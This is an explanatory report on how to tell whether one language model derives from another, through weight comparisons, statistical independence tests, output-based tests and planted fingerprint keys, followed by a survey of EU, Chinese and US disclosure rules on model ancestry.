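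Thakur and Khoury tested the score on 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights each. The 21 related pairs scored at least 0.855, even with up to 70% of the weights removed, and the 24 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.004. They also compared Llama-2-7B with public models of the same architecture. Its chat version and Vicuna scored above 0.99, CodeLlama scored 0.336, and seven independently trained models scored below 0.001.

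The formal statistical support for this last result is modest. The method declares two models related if their score exceeds the highest score among n unrelated models, so the lowest p-value it can give is 1/(n + 1), or 1/8 with seven models. The gap between 0.336 and 0.001 is more persuasive than the p-value, but estimating how often an unrelated model would cross it would require testing many more.

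| Measurement | Changes it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between weights | Fine-tuning, quantisation, merging | Fails when the dimensions or the order of units change |
| Standard-deviation curves | Fine-tuning, long continued training | Unrelated models already look similar |
| Singular values | Fine-tuning, reordering, rotation | May not separate related from unrelated models |
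| Residual-branch products | Fine-tuning, pruning of single weights, quantisation, reordering | Needs models with equal depth and width |

The weakness listed in the singular-value row comes from Thakur and Khoury's comparison. On their small language models, a distance based on singular values rated a related pair as closer than an unrelated pair only 73% of the time, even though nobody had disguised the models.

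### Independence tests

A similarity score needs a threshold, which researchers usually set using a limited set of known pairs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on those pairs by generating the comparison cases from the model itself.

The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If A's random starting weights had come with units 1 and 2 exchanged, ordinary training would have produced the same model with those units exchanged. An independent model should therefore match A's order no better than any other order, while a fine-tune of A inherits A's order.

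Suppose a layer has three units, with one incoming weight each. The weights are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2 in A, and 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 in B. Multiplying the weights in matching positions and adding the products gives 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.98. The other five orders of A's units give lower totals. If the models were independent, the actual order would give the highest total with a probability of 1/6.

Real layers have far too many orders to try them all, so the software shuffles A's units at random T times. If k of the shuffled copies resemble B more closely than the original A does, the p-value is

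p = (1 + k) / (T + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. Independent models would produce a p-value this low at most 1% of the time. The probability that the models are related also depends on how common copying is among the models under comparison, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this probability is 99%.

The p-value is exact if the random starting weights are equally likely under any reordering of the units and training treats all units alike. Standard training methods meet both conditions, but a method that set each unit's learning rate by its position would break the second. Only one of the two models has to meet the conditions, so A's owner, who knows how A was trained, can rely on the p-value without trusting whoever published B.

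Reaching a p-value of one in a million by shuffling would take 999,999 shuffles. Zhu and colleagues avoid shuffling by pairing each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then using Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the pairing follows the original order. This correlation has a known distribution for independent models, so the p-value can be calculated directly. A hidden layer in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 units, enough for a correlation of only 0.1 to give a p-value below 10⁻²⁴.

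Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 pairs that were not independent, including those with Llemma, had extremely small p-values. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama-2-70B.

These tests count two models as independent if their training began from separate random starting weights, even if they were trained on the same data or one is a student distilled from the other. Two fine-tunes of A, such as B and C, count as dependent although neither descends from the other.

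The exact test misses a fine-tune's relationship to its base model if the fine-tune's hidden units are reordered after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which runs both models on the same inputs and matches their hidden units by activity before comparing them. It can compare models with different architectures and identify which parts they share. For example, it matched the layers of Llama-3.2-3B to the Llama-3.1-8B layers that Meta had made them from. The second test doesn't give an exact p-value, but its output behaved much like one on 141 pairs of independent models.

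### Family trees and the direction of descent

Swapping A and B does not change the cosine between them. The same is true of the other scores above, so a high score shows that two models are related but not which came first.

Suppose someone finds models A, B and C without labels and measures the distances between their weights. A and B are 1.0 apart, A and C are 1.2 apart, and B and C are 1.56 apart. The shortest set of links that connects all three joins A to B and A to C. A could be the parent of both, but the lineage could also run from B through A to C, or from C through A to B. The distances alone are not enough to determine which history is correct.

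*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) sets out the task of recovering such trees from weights alone. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) says the method uses the distances between weights to place the links and kurtosis to decide their direction. An algorithm then finds the directed tree whose links have the lowest total score.

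Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. It is the average of ((w − w̄)/s)⁴, where w is a weight, w̄ is the mean and s is the standard deviation. The lists (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) both have a standard deviation of 1, but their kurtosis is 1 and 4. Kurtosis can help show which of two models is the parent only if fine-tuning shifts it the same way each time. A fine-tune that shifts it the other way can reverse an arrow in the tree. The method also assumes that each model has a single parent, so it cannot represent M.

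Ogawa and colleagues find the direction of descent without reading weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the texts it trained on, and models fine-tuned from it keep much of this improvement. Suppose B is a fine-tune of A on legal texts, and D is a fine-tune of B on medical texts. B then predicts legal texts better than A does, and D predicts both legal and medical texts better than A does. This pattern fits a chain from A through B to D, but not the reverse.

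On 25 artificial family trees, the main method identified the correct parent for 74% of the models when it used the actual training examples. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in the seven-model trees that made up most of the test. The software was given the original ancestor and the complete list of fine-tuning tasks, and no model was missing from the tree. An investigator working with models from a public site can rarely rely on any of these conditions. So even in favourable conditions, it is much less certain which model descends from which than whether they are related.

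### modelDNA and the rate of false accusations

*modelDNA*, by Bin Adil and Aamir, combines several of these measurements in a tool that anyone can run on an ordinary computer. It uses the cosine, the standard-deviation curves, the singular values and a comparison of smaller sets of weights, such as biases. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes or so. It always samples the same positions, so the samples from two models of the same shape line up.

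A statistical model converts the four measurements into a probability of descent. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above, and only suggestive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90. This inconclusive range is wide because *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as worse than a missed copy.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool in July 2026 on 15 public models with documented parents, using 8 candidate base models. They excluded two of the 15 from the scoring because the tool was not designed to handle them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the tool reported no match for it. The tool matched the other 13 to their true parents, each with a probability of at least 0.943. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families, where the highest probability was 0.660.

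A test that makes no errors in 107 comparisons could still have an error rate of about 2.8%. If the true rate is q and the comparisons are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − q)¹⁰⁷. This chance is 5% when q is about 2.8%, which is therefore the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons between unrelated models would produce about 280 false accusations. The true rate may be far lower, but the 107 comparisons reuse the same few models, so they provide less evidence than 107 separate pairs would.

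Comparing a model with more candidates increases its risk of a false match. *modelDNA* compares a new model with up to 37 base models. If each comparison had a 2.8% chance of error, independently of the others, an unrelated model would have about a 65% chance of matching at least one of them. At the same error rate, a leaderboard that checked 100 unrelated models against one another would make 4,950 comparisons and produce about 140 false links on average. As Burnat and Davidson's simulations showed for data markets, false links can be worse than missed ones when a system pays or counts by cluster.

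To bring the upper limit on the false-match rate down to one in 10,000, a test would need about 30,000 comparisons of unrelated models without an error. Even a rate that low might not be enough if real copies are rare. For example, if 10 of 10,000 pairs are copies, a test that catches all ten but has a higher false-match rate of 0.1% will also flag about ten unrelated pairs, so about half of the pairs it flags will be false matches.

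An advantage of Zhu and colleagues' exact test is that its user can choose the rate of false matches. In 10,000 comparisons of unrelated models, a threshold of 0.01 would produce about 100 false matches, and a threshold of one in a million would produce 0.01 on average. These rates depend on the test's assumptions about training, but setting the threshold does not require thousands of known unrelated models.

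### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merge such as M resembles both of its parents, so a test for a single parent gives an incomplete answer. *modelDNA* can also use the same weight samples to estimate how much each parent contributed.

In the invented family, one weight is 0.500 in A, 0.510 in B, 0.480 in C and 0.498 in M. Suppose a second weight is 0.200 in A, 0.230 in B, 0.210 in C and 0.222 in M. Subtracting A's weights leaves only the changes:

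| Weight | B − A | C − A | M − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.010 | −0.020 | −0.002 |
| Second | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

If M contains a share β of B and a share γ of C, then

0.010β − 0.020γ = −0.002

0.030β + 0.010γ = 0.022.

Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 0.070β = 0.042, so β is 0.6. Putting this into the second equation gives γ = 0.4. These two shares add up to 1, so A's share is 0.

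Real merges involve rounding, so the software looks for the shares that fit about half a million sampled weights with the smallest squared error. It subtracts A because the complete lists of weights for B and C are almost identical, and a little rounding noise could otherwise change the estimated shares drastically. Subtracting A leaves the changes made by the separate fine-tuning runs, which point in very different directions and are easy to tell apart.

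Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B combines three models with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the software estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B, which merges two models in proportions that vary with depth, the estimates for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published proportions.

Correct shares do not prove that a model is a merge. By chance, an ordinary fine-tune of A can fit slightly better as a mixture of B and C than as a copy of either. *modelDNA* therefore reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error that the best single parent leaves. For Monarch-7B, the mixture removed only 22%, partly because the model's makers had used a merging method that drops some changes at random, so the tool classified the result as ambiguous.

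The user also has to supply the right candidates. If C is missing from the list, the best fit for the two weights above is 64% B and 36% A, which is plausible but wrong.

### Attention and fine-tuning trajectories

Direct comparison of weights fails after some changes, such as structured pruning, that leave much of the model's internal activity intact. Zhang and colleagues measure this activity with 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. They record how the different word shifts the model's attention, which sets how much each word influences the others. They summarise each shift by its three largest singular values and compare the resulting patterns between models. The test requires running the model with access to its internal values and takes about five minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion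 weights.

The patterns changed less than the weights did. CodeLlama and Llemma scored 0.989 and 0.986 against Llama-2-7B, and all the pruned models scored at least 0.987. In a test with 36 related and 33 unrelated models, however, a threshold of 0.25 caught all the related ones but, judging from the reported precision, also flagged 8 unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.90 flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 related ones.

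*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the change in weights between two models fits the change in what they have learned. To check whether model B came from model A, the method constructs an artificial model to represent what fine-tuning altered. Its weights are Z + A − B, where Z is the weights from which A's own training started. Neural networks trained on known parent and child pairs then convert the responses of all three models into lists of numbers. If B descends from A, combining the lists for B and the artificial model should give something close to the list for A.

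Tests of the method covered more than 500 ResNet-18 image classifiers and smaller collections of other classifiers, image generators and language models. The method recognised 99% to 100% of related classifiers across several generations, with false-match rates of up to 2%. For language models, it recognised 97% of related pairs in a Llama 3.1 family, with a false-match rate of 2%, and 99% in a Qwen2.5 family, with a false-match rate of 1%.

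The scores also fell with each generation. In the ResNet-18 families, they were mostly about 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, compared with 0 to 0.20 for unrelated models. These differences help to reject false claims of having made the direct parent. But the method needs A's starting weights, which publishers rarely release. For the Llama family, Shang and colleagues had to use Llama-3.1-8B itself as Z and treat its first fine-tunes as the parents.

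| Method | Test | Related models found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact independence test | 210 pairs | 69 of 69 | Limited by the chosen p-value |
| Residual-branch products | 45 pairs of small models | 21 of 21 at the best threshold | 0 of 24 |
| Four combined measurements | 13 suspects, 107 unrelated comparisons | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Attention patterns, threshold 0.25 | 69 models | 36 of 36 | 8 of 33 |
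| Attention patterns, threshold 0.90 | 69 models | 28 of 36 | 0 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning trajectory | Two language-model families | 97% and 99% | 2% and 1% |

The rows are not a ranking, because each group chose its own models and some tests were much harder than others. A false-match rate of 1% to 2% would be tolerable for choosing which models to investigate, but far too high for automatic accusations on a site with millions of models.

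### How much does deliberate disguise help?

Most people who fine-tune a model do not try to hide its origin, but someone who does can change the stored weights without changing what the model computes, which is enough to defeat the simplest tests. When Thakur and Khoury disguised the fine-tuned versions of four public models with 7 to 8 billion weights in this way, the cosine between weights fell by more than 93% in every case. Their score was unaffected because such changes cancel out by construction in the residual-branch products.

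A disguise is harder to counter when it targets a particular test. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury lowered the score from their own test to the threshold for unrelated models, which reduced performance by 1.5%. Pushing the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. A 1.5% loss is small for someone who wants to conceal a copied model, though that figure may not carry over to large language models.

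Keeping part of a test secret offers some protection. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew 12 of their 60 prompt pairs and trained a model to suppress the attention pattern. The score on those pairs fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but it stayed at 0.991 on fresh prompts. They tested only one pair of related models, with a short training run, so a more determined attacker might do better.

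*modelDNA* acknowledges that a disguise can defeat three of its four measurements, and relies on the fourth, singular values. This is a weak defence, because singular values did poorly in Thakur and Khoury's comparison. A more useful idea is to treat disagreement between the measurements as a warning. For example, a model with similar singular values but unrelated weights deserves a closer look.

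A match is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. Any of these tests should detect R if it is a copy of B with a few altered weights, but they may miss a carefully disguised copy, so a negative result is only weak evidence that R's uploader trained it himself.

### Distillation, closed models and ownership

A distilled student inherits no weights from its teacher, so comparing their weights does not reveal the relationship. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, the same as unrelated models, even though distillation had made their answers more alike. Shang and colleagues recognised some distilled classifiers by distilling them back into the teacher's architecture. The teacher had an accuracy of 90%, and the method recognised 76% of students with an accuracy of 65% and 36% of those with an accuracy of 49%.

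Many commercial models are available only through an online service, and their weights are private. *TokenPrint* (2026) points out that most weight-based methods need access to the weights and work mainly when one model has inherited them from another. A court or a contract might give an investigator access to a closed model's weights, but an ordinary customer can't run any of these tests on it.

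Even a correct match does not establish ownership. B and R would match equally well if B's maker had copied R. Upload dates and log entries can show who published first, but not who made the weights. The match also doesn't show that R was made without permission, since R's uploader may have a licence from B's maker. *modelDNA* therefore reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

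## Tests that infer ancestry from a model's outputs

Nobody can centrally monitor how people use a model with public weights, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose R's uploader keeps R's weights private and sells access through an online chat service. B's maker can still send the service questions and compare R's answers with B's. Unrelated models also give many of the same answers, so he has to decide how much agreement is suspicious.

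### Agreement compared with unrelated models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use unrelated models as the baseline. Their test, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference, has five steps:

1. Choose short random prompts. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
2. Send the same prompts to the suspect, the candidate parent and several control models. The controls should have similar abilities to the candidate but clearly not be ancestors of the suspect.
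3. Compare only the first token of each answer. The suspect's agreement with another model is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match.
4. For each control, calculate a p-value for the candidate's lead over it, meaning the chance of a lead at least this large if the true agreement rates were equal.
5. Correct for multiple tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

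The test reports descent only if every comparison passes. In an example with invented agreement rates, R agrees with B on 46% of prompts, and the controls are three unrelated models, X, Y and V.

| Control | Agreement with R | p-value with 1,000 prompts | p-value with 3,000 prompts | Highest p-value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 30% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Y | 38% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.025 |
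| X | 43% | 0.089 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

The p-values come from the standard formula for comparing two proportions, z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/T), where μ and μᵢ are R's agreement with B and with the control, p̄ is their average, and T is the number of prompts. For X and 1,000 prompts, z is 0.03/0.0222, or 1.35, which is too small to pass. With 3,000 prompts, the same rates give a z of 2.34, and R passes the test as a derivative of B.

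The 5% level limits the risk of wrongly concluding that R agrees with B more than with any control. Even when that conclusion is correct, an accusation could be false, because R might agree with B for a reason other than ancestry, such as similar training data. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that no formula covers this second risk, so they measured it on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real (precision), and the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships (recall).

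For models with fewer than 1 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts instead of 500 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample makes small leads statistically significant, like R's three-point lead in the example, and small leads are more likely than large ones to have a cause other than descent. The choice of controls affected precision much more. With only four controls picked at random, precision was 55% in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied one.

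These figures come from searches for an unknown parent. Precision was close to 100% when the tester named the suspected parent in advance, as B's maker would. Derivatives made up 383 of the 531 models in the larger collection, so precision would probably be lower where derivatives are rarer.

### When the service changes the prompt

Chat services usually place the user's text inside a template with markers and instructions that the user never sees. R may therefore receive a different prompt from the one B's maker ran through B. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured the effect on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. It used the AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The agreement test had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received raw text, but 0.556 when each received its recommended format.

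The paper proposes a rival multiple-choice test that depends less on wording. The tester uses the source model's output probabilities to select 40 questions from 3,000. In each, the source prefers the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model rarely chooses it. Shared errors are better evidence of ancestry than shared correct answers, which any capable model may give. The suspect model answers each question with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's choices.

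In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched 39 of its parent's 40 choices, while Qwen3-1.7B, which counted as unrelated, matched 10. With 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version matched 32 and Qwen3-1.7B matched 21.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the test found 87.8% of related ones. It found 93.5% in a second experiment that varied the system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings. The first experiment had 672 unrelated pairs, so the 1% is about seven pairs. Neither experiment included attempts to evade detection, and Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on a score alone.

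### Behavioural family trees

B's maker has one suspect in mind, but a researcher may want to map hundreds of models. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics, treating prompts as genes and the tokens that follow them as variants of those genes. Each model completes 128 prompts 32 times, or 4,096 queries in total. The frequency of each completion estimates its probability, and the similarity between two models is

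S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the same completion, and the sums run over all prompts and completions. Suppose that after "I", one model writes "like" 75% of the time and "love" 25%, while another writes each half the time. Then S is 0.5/√(0.625 × 0.5), or 0.89. The distance between the models is −log S, here 0.11. If two models have different tokenizers, the software compares the first four characters of each completion instead.

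A standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree. For five models from the Mistral family, the tree's branches matched the documented history. Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. Their trees have no root, so they don't show the direction of descent, and the algorithm can't give M two parents.

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the meaning of whole answers. Each model answers 600 prompts, and a separate language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The software joins each model's lists and compresses the result with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between models. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for closed models.

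The study covered 305 models. To test the method, Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs with a documented relationship and 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier on 80% of them. The best version had an AUC of 0.992 on the rest, compared with 0.788 for a classifier that used PhyloLM distances. However, each test set had only about 33 pairs, and two models picked at random are usually easier to tell apart than, for example, a parent and a sibling.

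The distance is also a poor measure of how much fine-tuning a model has had. Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on ten mathematics examples moved it 0.69 from its parent, and with 10,000 examples the distance was only 0.80.

### The effect of shared training data

*TokenPrint* tests whether similar behaviour indicates shared weights. It runs each model's network once on each of 250 prompts and lists the 20 most probable next tokens. For each prompt, the overlap between two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Two lists that share 10 of their 20 tokens have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The overlap is then averaged over all the prompts.

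| Relationship | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 0.48 |
| Fine-tune and its documented base | 0.39 |
| Same lineage group, different size | 0.38 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

The models in the first row are Pythia models of different sizes, which learned from the same text but share no weights. Models from three organisations, all trained on a text collection called the Pile, also overlapped with Pythia, by 0.35 to 0.43 after a correction for common vocabulary, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. One organisation's models had a different type of architecture.

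The second row is a low estimate for ordinary fine-tuning. It covers only three pairs, and in each the derivative is another company's model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version had an overlap of 0.81. The instruction-tuned version and its 4-bit copy had an overlap of 0.82, so the score barely separates a quantised copy from a fine-tune.

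Overlap is more useful for narrowing down candidates. For five R1 distillations, the true base was the closest of 33 candidates once and the second closest four times. In two of those four cases, the closest candidate was the base's own instruction-tuned version.

### Traces of training order

Two models trained on the same data usually received it in different orders. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether one model derives from another, model A. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a fine-tune of A inherits A's pattern. If A's developer shuffled the data, an independent model should not systematically favour the texts that came last in A's training, even if it was trained on all the same texts.

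To test R, A's developer samples texts from A's training data and computes the probability that R assigns to each one. The developer divides each probability by the one an unrelated reference model assigns to the same text, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. The developer then calculates the rank correlation between these ratios and the texts' positions in A's training order. Because that order was random, the p-value is exact if R is independent of A.

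The correlations are only about 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text, roughly 315,000 passages to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸ when the correlation is 0.01. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, another family with public training data, and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three Pythia fine-tunes with the weakest results had also become much worse at predicting their base models' training data.

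The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. Pythia-2.8B-deduped was supposed to be trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the text in the ordinary version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This may be the same mix-up that hash checks found in the archive of Pythia-2.8B.

The test is easiest if the service reports the probability of any text the tester supplies. If it returns only text, the tester can ask R to continue each passage and estimate the probabilities from its predictions. Kuditipudi and colleagues still got low p-values with a single query per estimate.

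Inferring ancestry is much harder if the tester can't query R and sees only, for example, the posts of a social media account. One method counts the eight-token phrases that the posts share with each batch of A's training data. Even with 1.28 million tokens of text from an unmodified Pythia model, the typical p-value was 0.025. A second method repeats the end of A's training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether A predicts the posts better than the retrained copies do. For very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But this method stopped working once the copier had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as A's training used.

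Outsiders can run these tests only if they have A's training data in the order A trained on it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their data private could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The order also has to be genuine, since a developer who had already measured R's probabilities could invent an order to match them. Logging a hash of the order before any dispute would rule this out.

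### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also prepare evidence before releasing a model. Suppose A's developer chooses a secret prompt, called the key, and a random answer of 40 binary digits. The developer then trains A on the pair repeatedly until A gives the answer whenever it receives the key. If R later gives the same answer to the key, coincidence is unlikely, because an unrelated model would produce that answer about once in a trillion attempts.

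That figure applies only if the developer chose the key in advance. Otherwise, the developer could search for a prompt that R already answers strangely and falsely claim to have planted it. Logging a hash of the key and answer before A's release prevents this. Revealing a key in a dispute lets people with other copies block it, so it helps to plant several.

Unlike similarity scores, planted keys can show which of two models descends from the other. If B descends from A and each was given its own key, B should respond to both keys and A only to its own. But the method works only for models that a developer marked in advance, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that the extra training needed to plant a key may reduce a model's quality.

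They also say that planted marks may not survive ordinary customisation. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning often destroyed a related kind of mark, a watermark in the model's choice of words. Merging by averaging keeps A but shrinks B's changes, so a key planted in A has a good chance of surviving in M, while one planted during B's fine-tuning may be too weak to produce its answer. R's failure to respond to a key is therefore only weak evidence that R is independent.

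The tests in this section require different kinds of access to the suspect and different preparation by the tester:

| Test | Needed from the suspect | Needed by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with controls | First token of each answer | Candidate parent and unrelated models |
| Multiple-choice errors | Text answers | Candidate's output probabilities |
| PhyloLM | Repeated short completions | Completions from other models |
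| LLM DNA | Text answers | Answers from other models |
| TokenPrint | At least the five most probable tokens | The same lists for other models |
| Training order | Probabilities of chosen texts, or many predictions | Parent's training data in order |
| Planted key | One text answer | Key planted before release |

TokenPrint normally reads a layer near the end of the network, which requires the weights. The five-token version uses only the final output and separates lineage groups about as well, with an AUC of 0.87.

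### Distillation and the limits of output evidence

Two models can behave alike because they share an ancestor, training data or a teacher, or because one learned from the other's answers. DeepSeek's R1 distillations combine several of these causes. The closest match for the 14-billion-weight Qwen version was another R1 distillation with a different Qwen base, which scored 0.47, while its true base scored 0.46. The two distillations' shared teacher or shared Qwen ancestry may explain this.

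Dedicated distillation detectors have a narrower purpose than the general tests above. According to *TokenPrint*, they test whether one particular student learned from one particular teacher. The general tests' error rates do not measure how reliably this can be detected. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 87.8%, for example, combines distilled models with fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies, and their 1% false-positive rate is for models with no shared lineage. To measure how often a detector wrongly links a student to a teacher, researchers would need controls that learned from the same public data without the teacher, as well as students of other teachers.

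A test based on training order also cannot reliably distinguish a fine-tune of A from a student trained from scratch on A's outputs. A low p-value rules out an independent model that merely used the same data. But text generated by A contains traces of A's training order, and a student that learned from enough of that text might inherit them. Comparing the weights would distinguish the two cases.

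How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. On a panel of voting models, strong behavioural overlap between two models is a good reason to count their votes for less, whatever the cause. It also justifies asking R's uploader for documentation. Accusing him of copying B requires stronger evidence, ideally a comparison of the weights. If R's weights stay private, a planted key or a training-order result could support the accusation, provided the developer logged the key or the order beforehand.

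## What publishers must declare about ancestry, and what they do declare

If every publisher had to name a model's parents, investigators would need fingerprints mainly to detect false declarations. As of late 2026, the European Union, China and the United States all have rules that concern a model's origin. These rules rely on ordinary documents and don't cover many derived models.

### The EU's one-third rule

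The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that releases it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

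Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. Its documentation form has one field for the names of any general-purpose models that the provider modified and another for evidence of authenticity, such as a hash of the released files, where available.

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations. For models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, it is a third of 10²⁵. Anyone who modifies one of those models that heavily takes on the full set of systemic-risk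 duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Few fine-tunes come near the threshold. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If A was trained on 15 trillion tokens, B's maker would have to train B on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to become a provider. A fine-tune on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of those 5 trillion. Merging and quantising involve hardly any training, so the makers of M and Q would also stay below the threshold.

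A series of modifications can also add more than a third of the original training in total without producing a new provider. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, then trained CodeLlama-7B from it on 500 billion more. Another group trained Llemma-7B from CodeLlama on a further 200 billion. Together the additions come to 35% of the original training, but the other group added only 10%. Meta's share would not count, because later training by the original provider never creates a new model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. These models only illustrate the arithmetic, since Llama-2-7B falls slightly below the 10²³ operations at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

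Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation if the model has no systemic risk and they publish its weights, architecture and information on use. They still have to summarise the training content. The Commission's template for this summary covers synthetic data and the models that generated it, so the publisher of a distilled student may have to name the teacher publicly.

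None of these duties requires a tamper-evident record. Providers must keep their documentation up to date, but they can overwrite an earlier statement about a parent model. A hash on the form identifies the model's files but does not show whether the form itself has been changed. The one-third rule is also not definitive, because it comes from Commission guidelines that are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

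### Filing numbers in China

China regulates generative AI mainly through the services that offer it. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, require providers to use foundation models from lawful sources. Publicly available services that could influence opinion must also file with the authorities. In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China told operators of applications built on a filed model to display that model's name and filing number.

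This gives users more information about an application's underlying model than they get in most countries. But a filing number identifies a registration rather than a specific set of weights, as a hash would, so it could stay the same if an operator fine-tuned the filed model or quietly replaced it. Users also have to trust the regulator's list, because a filing number comes with no inclusion proof or other way to detect a later change.

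### "American" models in US procurement

US federal buyers have asked how a vendor made a model and, separately, which country controls it. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) describes White House guidance from December 2025 on the first question. Under the guidance, vendors must tell agencies how they built, trained or modified a language model, unless the agency acquires the model under a free, open-source licence.

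The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, dealt with national origin in a contract clause that went through three versions in 2026. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. It also banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' association, objected to the ban and wanted the clause to cover only core uses, where an AI system makes decisions or directly produces what the government ordered.

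The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate. According to Holland & Knight (2026), entities under the influence of an adversary government could not develop or operate the core model. The draft allowed incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, but did not specify whether a foreign base model counts as incidental. If a US company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen, the starting weights are open, but they are more than incidental to the result.

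GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies to contracts in which a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must still maximise the use of US-developed systems, and must also disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request. A US company that fine-tuned Qwen for its own reasons could have nothing to disclose under the second requirement.

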